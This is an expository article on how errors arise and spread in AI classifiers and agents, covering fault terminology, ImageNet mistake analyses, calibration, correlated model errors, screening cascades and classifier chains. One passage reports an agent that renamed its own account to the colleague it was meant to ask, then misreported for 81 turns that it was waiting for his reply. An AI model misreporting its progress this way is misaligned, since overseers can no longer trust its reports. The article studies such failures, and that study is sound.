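# Cascading and Isolated Errors in AI Agents and Classifiers: How They Arise and How to Test for Them

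## Isolated and cascading errors

An isolated error is a wrong judgement that no later decision takes as input. A cascading error is a mistake that causes further errors because later steps build on it. A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, such as labelling an email "spam". An agent works towards a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next, often with tools such as a web browser or a calculator. A mistake that does almost no harm in a classifier can ruin an agent's whole task.

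### Holistic judgements and chained decisions

A holistic judgement is a single decision based on the whole input, as when a classifier labels an image. A chained decision uses the results of the system's own earlier decisions. A classifier that labels a folder of photographs makes a series of holistic judgements, since no label is used to produce the next. An agent that plans a journey makes chained decisions when it picks dates to suit a flight and then a hotel to suit those dates. The same model can do both. A language model that returns only a one-word label comes close to making a holistic judgement. If it writes ten lines of reasoning first, each line depends on the lines before it, and the label is a chained decision.

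Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from great quantities of text to produce more of it. The harness is the software around the model: it builds the context (the material the model receives at each step), calls the tools and ends the run. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with the reasoning, actions and observations in order. Wang and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence,

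x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, …

where xₜ is the relevant state of the agent and its surroundings at step t, aₜ is the action, and oₜ₊₁ is the observed result. The notation shows the route a cascade takes. An error in x₃ can change the choice of a₃, the action changes what comes back as o₄, and both feed into x₄. A folder of photographs has no such links.

### A tomato taken for an apple

In an example from *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), a vision model labels a tomato "apple". The example can illustrate both isolated and cascading errors. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in a catalogue of 36 kinds of exception in agent workflows.

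In a photo-sorting job, one picture lands in the wrong album. The next picture gets the label it would have got anyway.

Sun and colleagues give an example from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot follows written instructions. In their version, an object detector passes its labels to a separate action planner. Suppose the instruction is to serve a chilled slice of apple, and the detector labels a tomato "apple". The robot picks up the tomato, slices it, chills a slice in the fridge and serves it. Every action would be right for an apple, so someone who read only the list of actions would find nothing to correct. No error message appears either, because "apple" is a valid output for the detector. Sun and colleagues call such errors silent.

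How much a wrong label matters depends on the task. If the detector had mistaken the bread for something else, the robot would have served the same meal. Sun and colleagues put this formally. Let o be a tool's output, o* the correct output, d(o, o*) the distance between them, and s the score on the whole task. An error is critical when the distance exceeds a threshold ε beyond which the score suffers:

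d(o, o*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o*)

Here ŷ is the system's final result. They applied the same idea when they built a test set from ALFRED runs, counting a detection as acceptable if its only mistakes concerned objects the task did not need. They point out that a better score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, therefore does not guarantee that the detector will recognise the tomato.

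A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors on 1,000 separate images. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, so most batches of that size will contain between 36 and 64 errors. Errors can also cluster because of a shared cause, as when twenty photographs from the same dim kitchen mislead the classifier in the same way. These errors are not a cascade, because correcting one would not change the others.

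Suppose an agent makes an error at step 3 of a 1,000-step run, and each of the other 999 steps is right for the state it started from. The agent's step accuracy, the share of steps that are correct in this sense, is 99.9%. Its task success, the share of whole runs that reach the required result, may still be zero, even though it made one-fiftieth as many errors as the classifier. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to make a first error, and a later section works through the formula.

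### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study the dependability of computer systems had terms for most of this before LLM agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that Wang and colleagues now apply to agents. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the kitchen example, the fault might be a gap in the detector's training, the error is the stored label "apple", and the failure is the tomato on the plate.

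Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues list several reasons: the system may never need the erroneous part of its state, new data may overwrite it, or redundancy may catch the error, as a second camera might in the kitchen. When an error does travel from one component to another, the term for it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Once the detector outputs the wrong label, the detector has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the planner that receives the label.

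For agents, it is convenient to consider each step separately and call a wrong step a fault. A root fault is one that no earlier mistake in the run caused. An inherited fault, which some papers call a cascade fault, follows from an earlier one. The wrong label is a root fault, and slicing the tomato is an inherited one. The first mistake is the earliest wrong step in the trajectory, and recovery means completing the task correctly despite an earlier mistake. A run can contain several root faults. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of them. An LLM did the annotation, and they do not report checking its agreement with human annotators.

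Slicing the tomato is an inherited fault if the step is judged against the task, but a correct step if it is judged against the state from which the robot started, which included the label "apple". Two people can therefore disagree about most of the steps in the same trajectory and both be right by their own standards. A figure for step errors means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

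### Plausibility, dependence and reversal

A step an agent takes may look reasonable by itself, later steps may depend on it, and someone may be able to undo it. Each of these properties can occur without the others, but discussions of agent errors often conflate them.

A step can look reasonable and be wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an agent on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, that chose accommodation with a three-night minimum stay for a two-night trip. The error is visible only when the booking is compared with the dates. Tools produce the same problem. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, treats a silent error as an intermediate value that has the right format and raises no exception but is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares several experiments of this kind and finds that silent failures were the hardest in all of them, although their numbers are not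 comparable. Plausibility mostly affects detection. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested an automatic detector on faults copied from real production incidents. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as a number or a required field, and 6 of 27 that were inside plausible text.

Errors cascade when later ones depend on earlier ones, regardless of how each error looks on its own. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account was odd, but waiting would have been sensible if the agent had really asked Alex.

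A task can still succeed when later steps depend on an error. In the *Outcome Monitors* experiments, corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where they could be traced. About two thirds of the episodes where values spread still passed, so counting only failed tasks would have missed most of the spreading. A step can also be wrong without anything ever using its result.

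Whether an error can be reversed depends on what the system acts on. A misfiled photograph can be moved in a moment, but a genuine email that a spam filter has permanently deleted cannot be recovered, though both errors are isolated. A wrong name that has spread through fifty files of a program is a cascading error, yet one command may reverse it. In the kitchen, correcting the label to "tomato" does not put the slices back together. Repeating an action does not always help either. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation carried out the external action twice in 53% of trials.

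Even when an error has not affected the outside world, restoring the agent to an earlier state may not fix it. Wang and colleagues judged from the records of 95 failed runs, without rerunning the agents, that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, they attributed the fault to the plan, the task brief or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

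A cascading error can have all these properties and still begin with an ordinary, plausible misjudgement of the sort classifiers make every day. The same detector can produce the same wrong label in both cases, misfiling a photograph in one and spoiling a meal in the other. The two types of error differ in what happens after the first mistake, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by inspecting that mistake alone.

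### Perception and calculation in people

Hogarth notes in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* that philosophers and scientists have discussed the human version of this contrast, between intuitive and analytic thought, for at least two millennia. In 1956, the psychologist Egon Brunswik contrasted perception, which makes frequent but mostly small errors, with explicit reasoning, which is usually exact but occasionally badly wrong. Perception might be stupid, he wrote, but "life has survived on relative stupidity from time immemorial". Peters, Hammond and Summers took up the comparison in 1974.

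Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) ran a fuller test in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*. They asked 21 highway engineers to judge the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of 40 rural roads in Colorado. Each engineer did this first from film strips, then from bar graphs, and finally by writing a formula to compute the answer. The researchers scored each engineer by the correlation between his answers and a benchmark for each quality: ratings by 91 citizens for beauty, accident rates over seven years for safety, and a standard engineering procedure for capacity.

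The formulas produced both the best and the worst performances. One engineer meant to give his less important factors a weight of .08 but wrote .8, so the factors he cared about least counted most. His average error was 44.2 on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers correlated at −.574 with the truth. Correcting that slip and a smaller one raised the correlation to .879 and moved him from the worst result on the task to the best. Slips that could ruin a whole performance were more common with formulas than with film strips or bar graphs, because a wrong weight affects the answers for all forty roads, while misjudging a film strip affects only one. Errors spread in agents for a similar reason.

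Even so, calculation was not reliably better. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better from film strips or bar graphs than with their own formulas, as did 11 of 21 on safety but only 3 of 21 on beauty. Hammond and colleagues found that the large slips did not fully explain this. Yet when they looked at how the three displays ranked across engineers, formulas tended to rank highest on all three tasks. *intuitions about intuition* summarises the same four researchers' 1987 article on the subject as showing that people do best when their way of thinking matches the task. The 1984 figures support part of this, since engineers tended to do worse the further their thinking was from the type the task called for, with an average correlation of about −.37. The study was small, and every engineer used the formulas last, after judging the same roads twice.

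The result applies to AI systems only by analogy, so it needs to be tested on them separately. A classifier's label resembles a judgement from a film strip, and an agent's run resembles a formula because one bad value can affect everything computed from it. But an agent's individual steps come from the same broad kind of trained network as a classifier's labels, so an agent may make the frequent small errors of perception and also let any one of them spread. Unlike a formula on paper, an agent also receives new observations as it works, some of which may contradict the mistake. A fair test would use the same model as both classifier and agent, and measure the size of its errors as well as their number.

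## How a single recognition judgement goes wrong

### From picture to label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. An image classifier feeds the grid through a network that computes features, which are numbers that rise when the picture contains a certain edge, texture or shape. The last layer combines the features into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

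pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the detector in the kitchen gives the tomato a score of 2.1 for "apple", 1.9 for "tomato" and 0 for "tennis ball". The probabilities are about 0.52, 0.42 and 0.06, so the label is "apple". Slightly better light might have added 0.3 to the tomato score and changed the label to "tomato". The planner receives only the word "apple", so it has no information about how close the scores were.

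A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, writes an answer that other software has to match to a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much this matching affects accuracy. They gave models the full list of 1,000 ImageNet class names and asked for one. One model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 43.4% when they counted every answer outside the list as wrong, and 52.7% when they replaced each such answer with the listed name closest in meaning, so about nine points of its apparent error came from the matching. The number of pictures in a batch and their order also changed accuracy, which could not happen if each label depended only on its own picture.

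### Where the errors arise

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a strong classifier, made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. A panel of five researchers judged each case and resolved disagreements through discussion. They set aside 298 cases because the model had been right, the case was unclear or the reference label was at fault. In one picture, the model had labelled an ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, searched for taxis in that city and found that they included the same type of car with the same design of number plate.

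The panel then sorted the 378 real mistakes by type.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Object missing from the class list but similar to a listed one | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Misleading cue | 13.8% | A desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

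Similar classes produce similar features, so a small difference in score decides between them. For example, the model confused the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, which are both large white dogs. Some classes also have no clear boundary in reality. The model labelled a ring of unbaked dough "bagel" where the reference label was "dough", and it is hard to say when during baking "bagel" becomes correct.

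Misleading cues come from regularities in the training pictures. Desktop computers usually stand on desks next to monitors, so a desk and a monitor raise the score for "desktop computer" even when no computer is in view. Vasudevan and colleagues searched for the training pictures most similar to a scene the model had wrongly labelled "dishwasher". Eight of the closest ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher visible. For a hammer labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The hammer was in the same position, unlike any other hammer in the test pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 such cues that mislead vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. The models judged that a person walking with ski poles was skiing and that a person near a lake was wet.

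Some inputs have no correct label on the classifier's list. Softmax probabilities add up to one over the listed classes, so a classifier without a "none of these" option has to label the chinchilla as some other animal. The chinchilla is an accidental case, but an attacker can also construct an input that a classifier handles badly, as a later section describes.

The reference label may also be wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven trained annotators relabelled the ImageNet validation pictures and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The original label often came from the search query used to find the picture, which explains how a suspension bridge could be labelled "pier". The annotators were not wildlife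 experts, and the team could correct a snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" only after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

Correcting the labels changed the gaps between models more than their ranking. Kisel and colleagues tested 31,250 of the pictures against both sets of labels. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, rose from 76.4% on the old labels to 82.4% on the new ones. EVA-02, the best classifier trained on ImageNet itself, stayed at about 90%, so the gap between them shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8. On the 1,894 single-label pictures where the new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%, probably because EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The new scores somewhat overstate every model's accuracy, because naming any object in a picture with several counts as correct, and so does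 any answer on the 1,345 pictures with no listed object.

### Why the errors look plausible

A wrong label is still a valid output, and most mistakes pick a class similar to the correct one. Similarity between classes or objects accounted for 78% of ViT-3B's mistakes. Even a cue that sometimes misleads a model is usually reliable. Most people with ski poles are skiing, so a model that relies on the poles will be right often enough for its answers to look sensible.

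Vision-language models also make plausible errors because they have learned which words tend to follow which. *VisualOverload* (2025) found that models reading text in crowded pictures often corrected the spelling, changing "accidunt" to "accident", for example. The wrong output then looks better than the correct answer would. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the category "prior bias" for answers that fit the type of scene but ignore the actual picture. Anyone who judges such an answer only by whether it makes sense will accept it.

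Many errors look plausible until someone checks the picture. The panel rated 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one case, the model labelled a tray of dough pieces "jigsaw puzzle". It made these mistakes even though it scored 97.8% on a set of 1,000 pictures, compared with 97.4% for the best human labeller. A later model, Greedy Soups, made only 249 mistakes, but the share that were major was not significantly lower, at 36%.

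*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared how models from different years described everyday scenes. The newer multimodal models overlooked, misidentified and invented objects less often than older ones. The only type of error that remained significant was what the study calls spatial dependence, where a model relies on different parts of the picture than people do.

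### Counting errors and weighing them

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mixes up. Each row is a true class and each column a label. Suppose someone tests the kitchen detector on 100 pictures of each of three objects:

| True class | Labelled "apple" | Labelled "tomato" | Labelled "tennis ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Tomato | 14 | 85 | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 2 | 0 | 98 |

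The overall accuracy is 273 out of 300, or 91%. The row for tomatoes shows that the detector finds 85% of them. The column for "apple" shows that 90 of the 106 objects labelled "apple" were apples, so the label is right 85% of the time. This last figure matters more to whoever has to act on the label. It would drop in a kitchen with ten tomatoes for every apple, because the detector would have many more tomatoes to mislabel.

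With 1,000 classes, the confusion matrix has a million cells, and nearly all are empty. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 481 confusions between pairs of classes. Most pairs occurred only once or twice, and the most common pairs, such as the American chameleon and the green lizard, occurred five times. Collecting better pictures of a few difficult classes would therefore have prevented only a small share of the errors.

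Accuracy treats all wrong labels alike. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argued that a self-driving car makes a worse mistake when it takes a person for a tree than when it takes a lamppost for one. They arranged classes in a hierarchy and measured a mistake's severity as the height of the lowest group that contains both the true class and the predicted one. If apples and tomatoes belong to "food" at height 1, and food and tennis balls belong to "object" at height 2, the detector made 23 mistakes of severity 1 and 4 of severity 2, an average of 31/27, or about 1.15. Bertinetto and colleagues applied this measure to well-known ImageNet networks from different years and found that the number of mistakes had fallen sharply but their severity had hardly changed. They suspected that the usual training method was partly responsible, since it penalises every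 wrong class equally.

Average severity can also fall because a classifier makes more mild mistakes. If the detector confused another 27 apples and tomatoes, it would make twice as many mistakes, but their average severity would fall to 58/54, or about 1.07. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that, at strong settings, the two training methods Bertinetto and colleagues had proposed lowered the average largely by adding mild mistakes, while the severe ones remained. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) therefore also reports the number of mistakes at each level.

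Distance in a hierarchy also doesn't measure how harmful a mistake is. A poisonous mushroom and an edible one may be close relatives, but confusing them can be dangerous. WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy on which ImageNet is based, puts "goblet" and "vase" four levels apart, although Vasudevan and colleagues considered the distinction between them a fine one.

Calibration concerns the probabilities that come with the labels. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and weights the gaps by the size of the bin:

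ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier gives 600 of its 1,000 labels a probability of 0.95, and 92% of them are right. It gives the other 400 a probability of 0.70, and 60% are right. The average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels, is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058. If the detector that labelled the tomato had been well calibrated, its probability of 0.52 for "apple" would have been a good reason to ask a person. But calibration describes groups of predictions, so it cannot show which of the labels at 0.95 are wrong.

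Researchers often have to estimate a vision-language model's confidence from its behaviour, for example by editing the picture slightly and checking whether the answer stays the same. A model that misreads a chart the same way every time will appear reliable under this method. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) tested the method on 900 questions about charts. The calibration error was 0.112 for a score based only on whether the answer stayed the same, and 0.066 for an alternative score. In 28 of the 97 errors of the type studied, none of the edits produced a detectable change.

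### When two classifiers make the same mistakes

Error consistency measures whether two classifiers go wrong on the same inputs. Two accurate classifiers will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement one would expect by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on a share

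expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the inputs. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two classifiers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong on the same pictures. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of pictures and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 0.82. If they agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. On 1,000 pictures, each classifier then makes 100 mistakes, and 60 of those are on the same pictures, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

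In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to compare people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. On line drawings, the most similar pair of networks had a kappa of 0.793, although one had 18 layers and the other 121. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.068 between a person and a typical network. The networks misclassified many of the same pictures, but people mostly misclassified different ones.

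Small samples make kappa unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy near 75%, and found that many results in an influential comparison of networks with brains were statistically unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues had 1,280 trials per observer for the mixed pictures but only 160 for the line drawings, so the low figure for people and networks is more reliable than the 0.793.

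Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer each classifier gave. Two networks that both misclassify a tomato count as agreeing even if one outputs "apple" and the other "tennis ball". *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared the answers themselves. It ran six vision-language models three times each on a test in which they had to follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, random errors would almost never match. Rerunning the same model would leave most of these errors undetected.

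### Reasoning before the answer

Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which turns a holistic judgement into a chained decision. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about pictures. They used GPT-5 to sort its failures by their main error. Perception errors, such as misreading a chart, accounted for 55.23% of the failures, even though two of the four benchmarks tested mathematics and logic. Logic errors, such as faulty arithmetic, accounted for 33.05%, and most of the rest were knowledge errors.

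These shares describe the model after it has finished reasoning. To see what the reasoning had changed, Tian and colleagues interrupted three models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose during the early part of the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. Vision-R1 had answered correctly at an earlier stop for some of the pictures it finally misread.

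How often this happened is less clear. The paper reports that stopping earlier could recover 32.35% of perception errors, but its introduction says a majority could be recovered. The two statements agree if 32.35% is instead a share of all failures, which would be 59% of the perception errors. The measure is also loose, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because one correct answer at any stop counts as a recovery. A model guessing at random among four options at five separate stops would be right at least once 76% of the time.

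They attribute this to the model relying less on the picture as its reasoning grows longer. Each new word depends on both the picture and the text so far, and the model gave more and more weight, or "attention", to the text. Showing the picture again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Rewarding a model during training for attending to the picture made almost no difference, with an average of 51.8% against 51.6% for standard training. Rewarding it for correctly judging statements about the picture while it reasoned raised the average to 56.0%. This suggests that measuring attention is a poor substitute for directly testing what the model can still recognise.

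Tian and colleagues also checked 500 failures by hand and found more than one type of error in fewer than 20. In the 16 cases their breakdown lists, a perception error came before a logic error in seven and after one in five, and the other four began with a knowledge error. The audit did not test how often errors spread within an answer. If a model reads 40 from a chart instead of 30 and then calculates flawlessly with 40, the misreading makes every later line wrong, but the answer contains only one type of error. An answer with two misreadings would also have counted as having one type. Still, perception and logic errors seldom appeared in the same answer, so a single category fairly describes most of these failures.

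### Shared blind spots

An isolated error ends with one input, but it can affect many people because they often use the same model. Suppose 10,000 people submit the same photograph to classifiers that are wrong 5% of the time. If the classifiers err independently, about 500 people will get a wrong label, and they can find the mistake by comparing results with others. If everyone uses the same deterministic model, either nobody gets a wrong label or all 10,000 do. The average number of errors over many photographs is the same, but when the shared model is wrong, no user has a correct label to compare against. As in the dim kitchen, the errors share a cause and do not form a cascade.

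Models with different training often make major mistakes on the same pictures, which limits the benefit of combining them. Vasudevan and colleagues compared four strong models that they had chosen for their different training. Of ViT-3B's 155 major mistakes, 68 were on pictures where at least three of the four models made a major mistake. Shared errors make majority voting less reliable. If three classifiers are each 90% accurate and err independently, two or more will be wrong on 2.8% of pictures. If each pair shares its errors as in the kappa example, two or more will be wrong on at least 6%.

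Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on a much larger scale. In one collection, 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models chose the same option 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

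Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are more plausible than others, and the questions that better models still get wrong may be those whose wrong options are hardest to reject. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to the overlap, because models that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong together. ImageNet's labels show how common such mistakes can be. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline, and the figures do not measure how much of the agreement comes from the models themselves.

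Kim and colleagues then simulated the consequences for hiring. Each firm ranked 60 real CVs for a job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not a count of errors, but it does show how little an applicant gains from applying elsewhere when the models agree. In a version where each firm had one vacancy, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

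When all the firms in the simulation used one model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. But the best-qualified applicants, according to human ratings, were less likely to be hired than when firms used different models. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their higher accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

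Shared errors also weaken the usual way of catching mistakes, which is to have another model check the answer. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested the effect on models that click on points in an image. A second call to GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of the first call's wrong clicks, while a different model repeated 39%. At one setting of the alarm for disagreement, the second call caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, and the other model caught 14.

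## What changes when classifiers feed one another

In many systems, one classifier's output determines what the next classifier receives, or whether it receives anything. Each classifier still makes one judgement from its whole input, but the system makes a chain of decisions, so mistakes can spread even when no agent is involved. By contrast, when two models check the same picture, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, but both start from the same evidence.

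### A wrong branch in a hierarchy

A hierarchical classifier picks a broad group first and then a class within it. Suppose a kitchen system sorts objects into "food", "utensil" and "toy", then passes each picture to a specialist classifier for that group. If the first classifier picks the right group 95% of the time, and the right specialist then picks the right class 90% of the time, the overall accuracy is

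0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or 85.5%. The toy specialist has no label for tomatoes, so it will mislabel any tomato it receives, however good it is with toys. The wrong group is a root fault and the wrong class an inherited one. Out of 1,000 pictures, the system gets 145 wrong: 50 because of the group and 95 because the right specialist made a mistake. Perfect specialists would raise the accuracy only to 95%.

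One remedy is to keep several branches open and compare the classes at the end:

P(class) = P(group) × P(class | group)

Suppose the first classifier gives a tomato a probability of 0.50 for "toy" and 0.45 for "food". The toy specialist then gives "ball" 0.60, and the food specialist gives "tomato" 0.90. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.30 for "ball" and 0.405 for "tomato", so the system correctly answers "tomato". It would have answered "ball" if it had followed only the likelier group. This method requires running two specialists instead of one. In deep hierarchies the number of branches grows quickly, so systems often keep only the few most probable at each level, a method called beam search.

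The remedy also relies on a specialist's probabilities for objects outside its group. If the toy specialist had given "ball" 0.95, the product would have been 0.475 and the system would have been wrong again.

Another option is to lower the threshold for sending items down an important branch. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) tried this with a model that decides which samples go to a second, expert model. A threshold of 0.30 was low enough to catch at least 95% of the damaged crops in validation, and it caught at least 96.5% in each of three test conditions. But 80.8% to 95.6% of all samples then went to the expert model, so the first stage did little to reduce the expert model's workload.

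### Screening cascades

In a screening cascade, each stage either rejects an item or passes it on, and the system accepts only items that pass every stage. "Cascade" here names the design and does not imply that errors spread. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to an object detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001. Their face detector checked a huge number of small windows in each picture, nearly all without a face. The first of its 38 stages used only two simple brightness features. It discarded about half of the windows without a face and kept almost every face, which left fewer windows for the slower stages.

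Let dᵢ be the share of true cases reaching stage i that the stage keeps, and fᵢ the share of false ones. For K stages, the whole cascade keeps

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K of the true cases

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K of the false ones

Ten stages that each keep 99% of true cases and 30% of false ones give D = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and F = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059. In a million windows containing 100 faces, the detector would find about 90 faces and raise about 6 false alarms. Chaining the stages removes most false alarms, but the misses accumulate. Each stage loses only 1% of the faces it receives, yet the cascade loses nearly 10%, and at 5% per stage it would lose 40%. Later stages cannot recover a face that an earlier one has discarded, so designers set the early stages to pass anything doubtful.

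This pattern depends on requiring an item to pass every stage. If passing any one stage were enough, the same ten stages would miss almost no faces but would raise false alarms on 97% of windows without faces.

The formulas are exact if each stage's rate is measured on the items that reach it. The figure of 6 in a million relies on the tenth stage rejecting 70% of the windows that the first nine accepted, which are usually the hardest. For this reason, Viola and Jones trained each stage on the false alarms of the stages before it. In the worst case, 30% of the windows without faces look so much like faces that every stage accepts them, and ten stages produce as many false alarms as one.

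Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated what happens between these extremes. In the example, a system returns a language model's answer only if every check accepts it. Half of the model's answers are wrong, and each check accepts all the correct answers and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. After ten independent checks, about 6 in a million of the returned answers would be wrong. If the correlation between any two checks on wrong answers is 0.3, 1.8% of the returned answers would be wrong, about 3,000 times as many. With that correlation, the first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those left, and the tenth accepts 86%, because the remaining errors are the ones the checks are worst at catching.

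More checks of the same type cannot remove wrong answers that pass every check of that type, so Han recommends varying the checks, for example by using a different model family or an outside source of evidence. Real checks also reject some correct answers, and Han shows that because of this, adding checks beyond a certain number can make the returned answers less reliable. The work is theoretical and uses only synthetic data, so it shows how much a moderate correlation between checks can matter but doesn't measure how correlated checks are in practice.

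### Classifier chains

Some items need several labels at once. A news article might be about football, an injury and a court case. The simplest method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, but this ignores relationships between labels, such as the fact that articles about football are also about sport. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2009), in *Classifier chains for multi-label classification*, proposed linking the classifiers:

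1. Put the labels in some order.
2. Train the classifier for each label on the item's features x and the true values of all earlier labels.
3. For a new item, run the classifiers in the same order and give each one the earlier predictions.

The predictions are then

ŷ₁ = h₁(x), ŷ₂ = h₂(x, ŷ₁), ŷ₃ = h₃(x, ŷ₁, ŷ₂), …

where hⱼ is the classifier for label j and ŷⱼ is its prediction. During training, the earlier labels are always right. In use they are predictions, and some are wrong. If "football" always came with "sport" in the training articles, the "sport" classifier will rely heavily on that label. When the first classifier misses "football", the second may then miss "sport" as well, even if the article describes a match in detail. Robots that learn by copying an expert have the same problem once they leave the expert's path, as a later section explains.

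*On the Problem of Error Propagation in Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2013) measures the effect of passing errors down a chain of classifiers. If each classifier errs independently with probability ε, the classifier at position j receives only correct labels with probability (1 − ε)ʲ⁻¹. At ε = 0.1, that is about 39% for the tenth classifier. Senge and colleagues expected real chains to do worse, because wrong inputs make further errors more likely.

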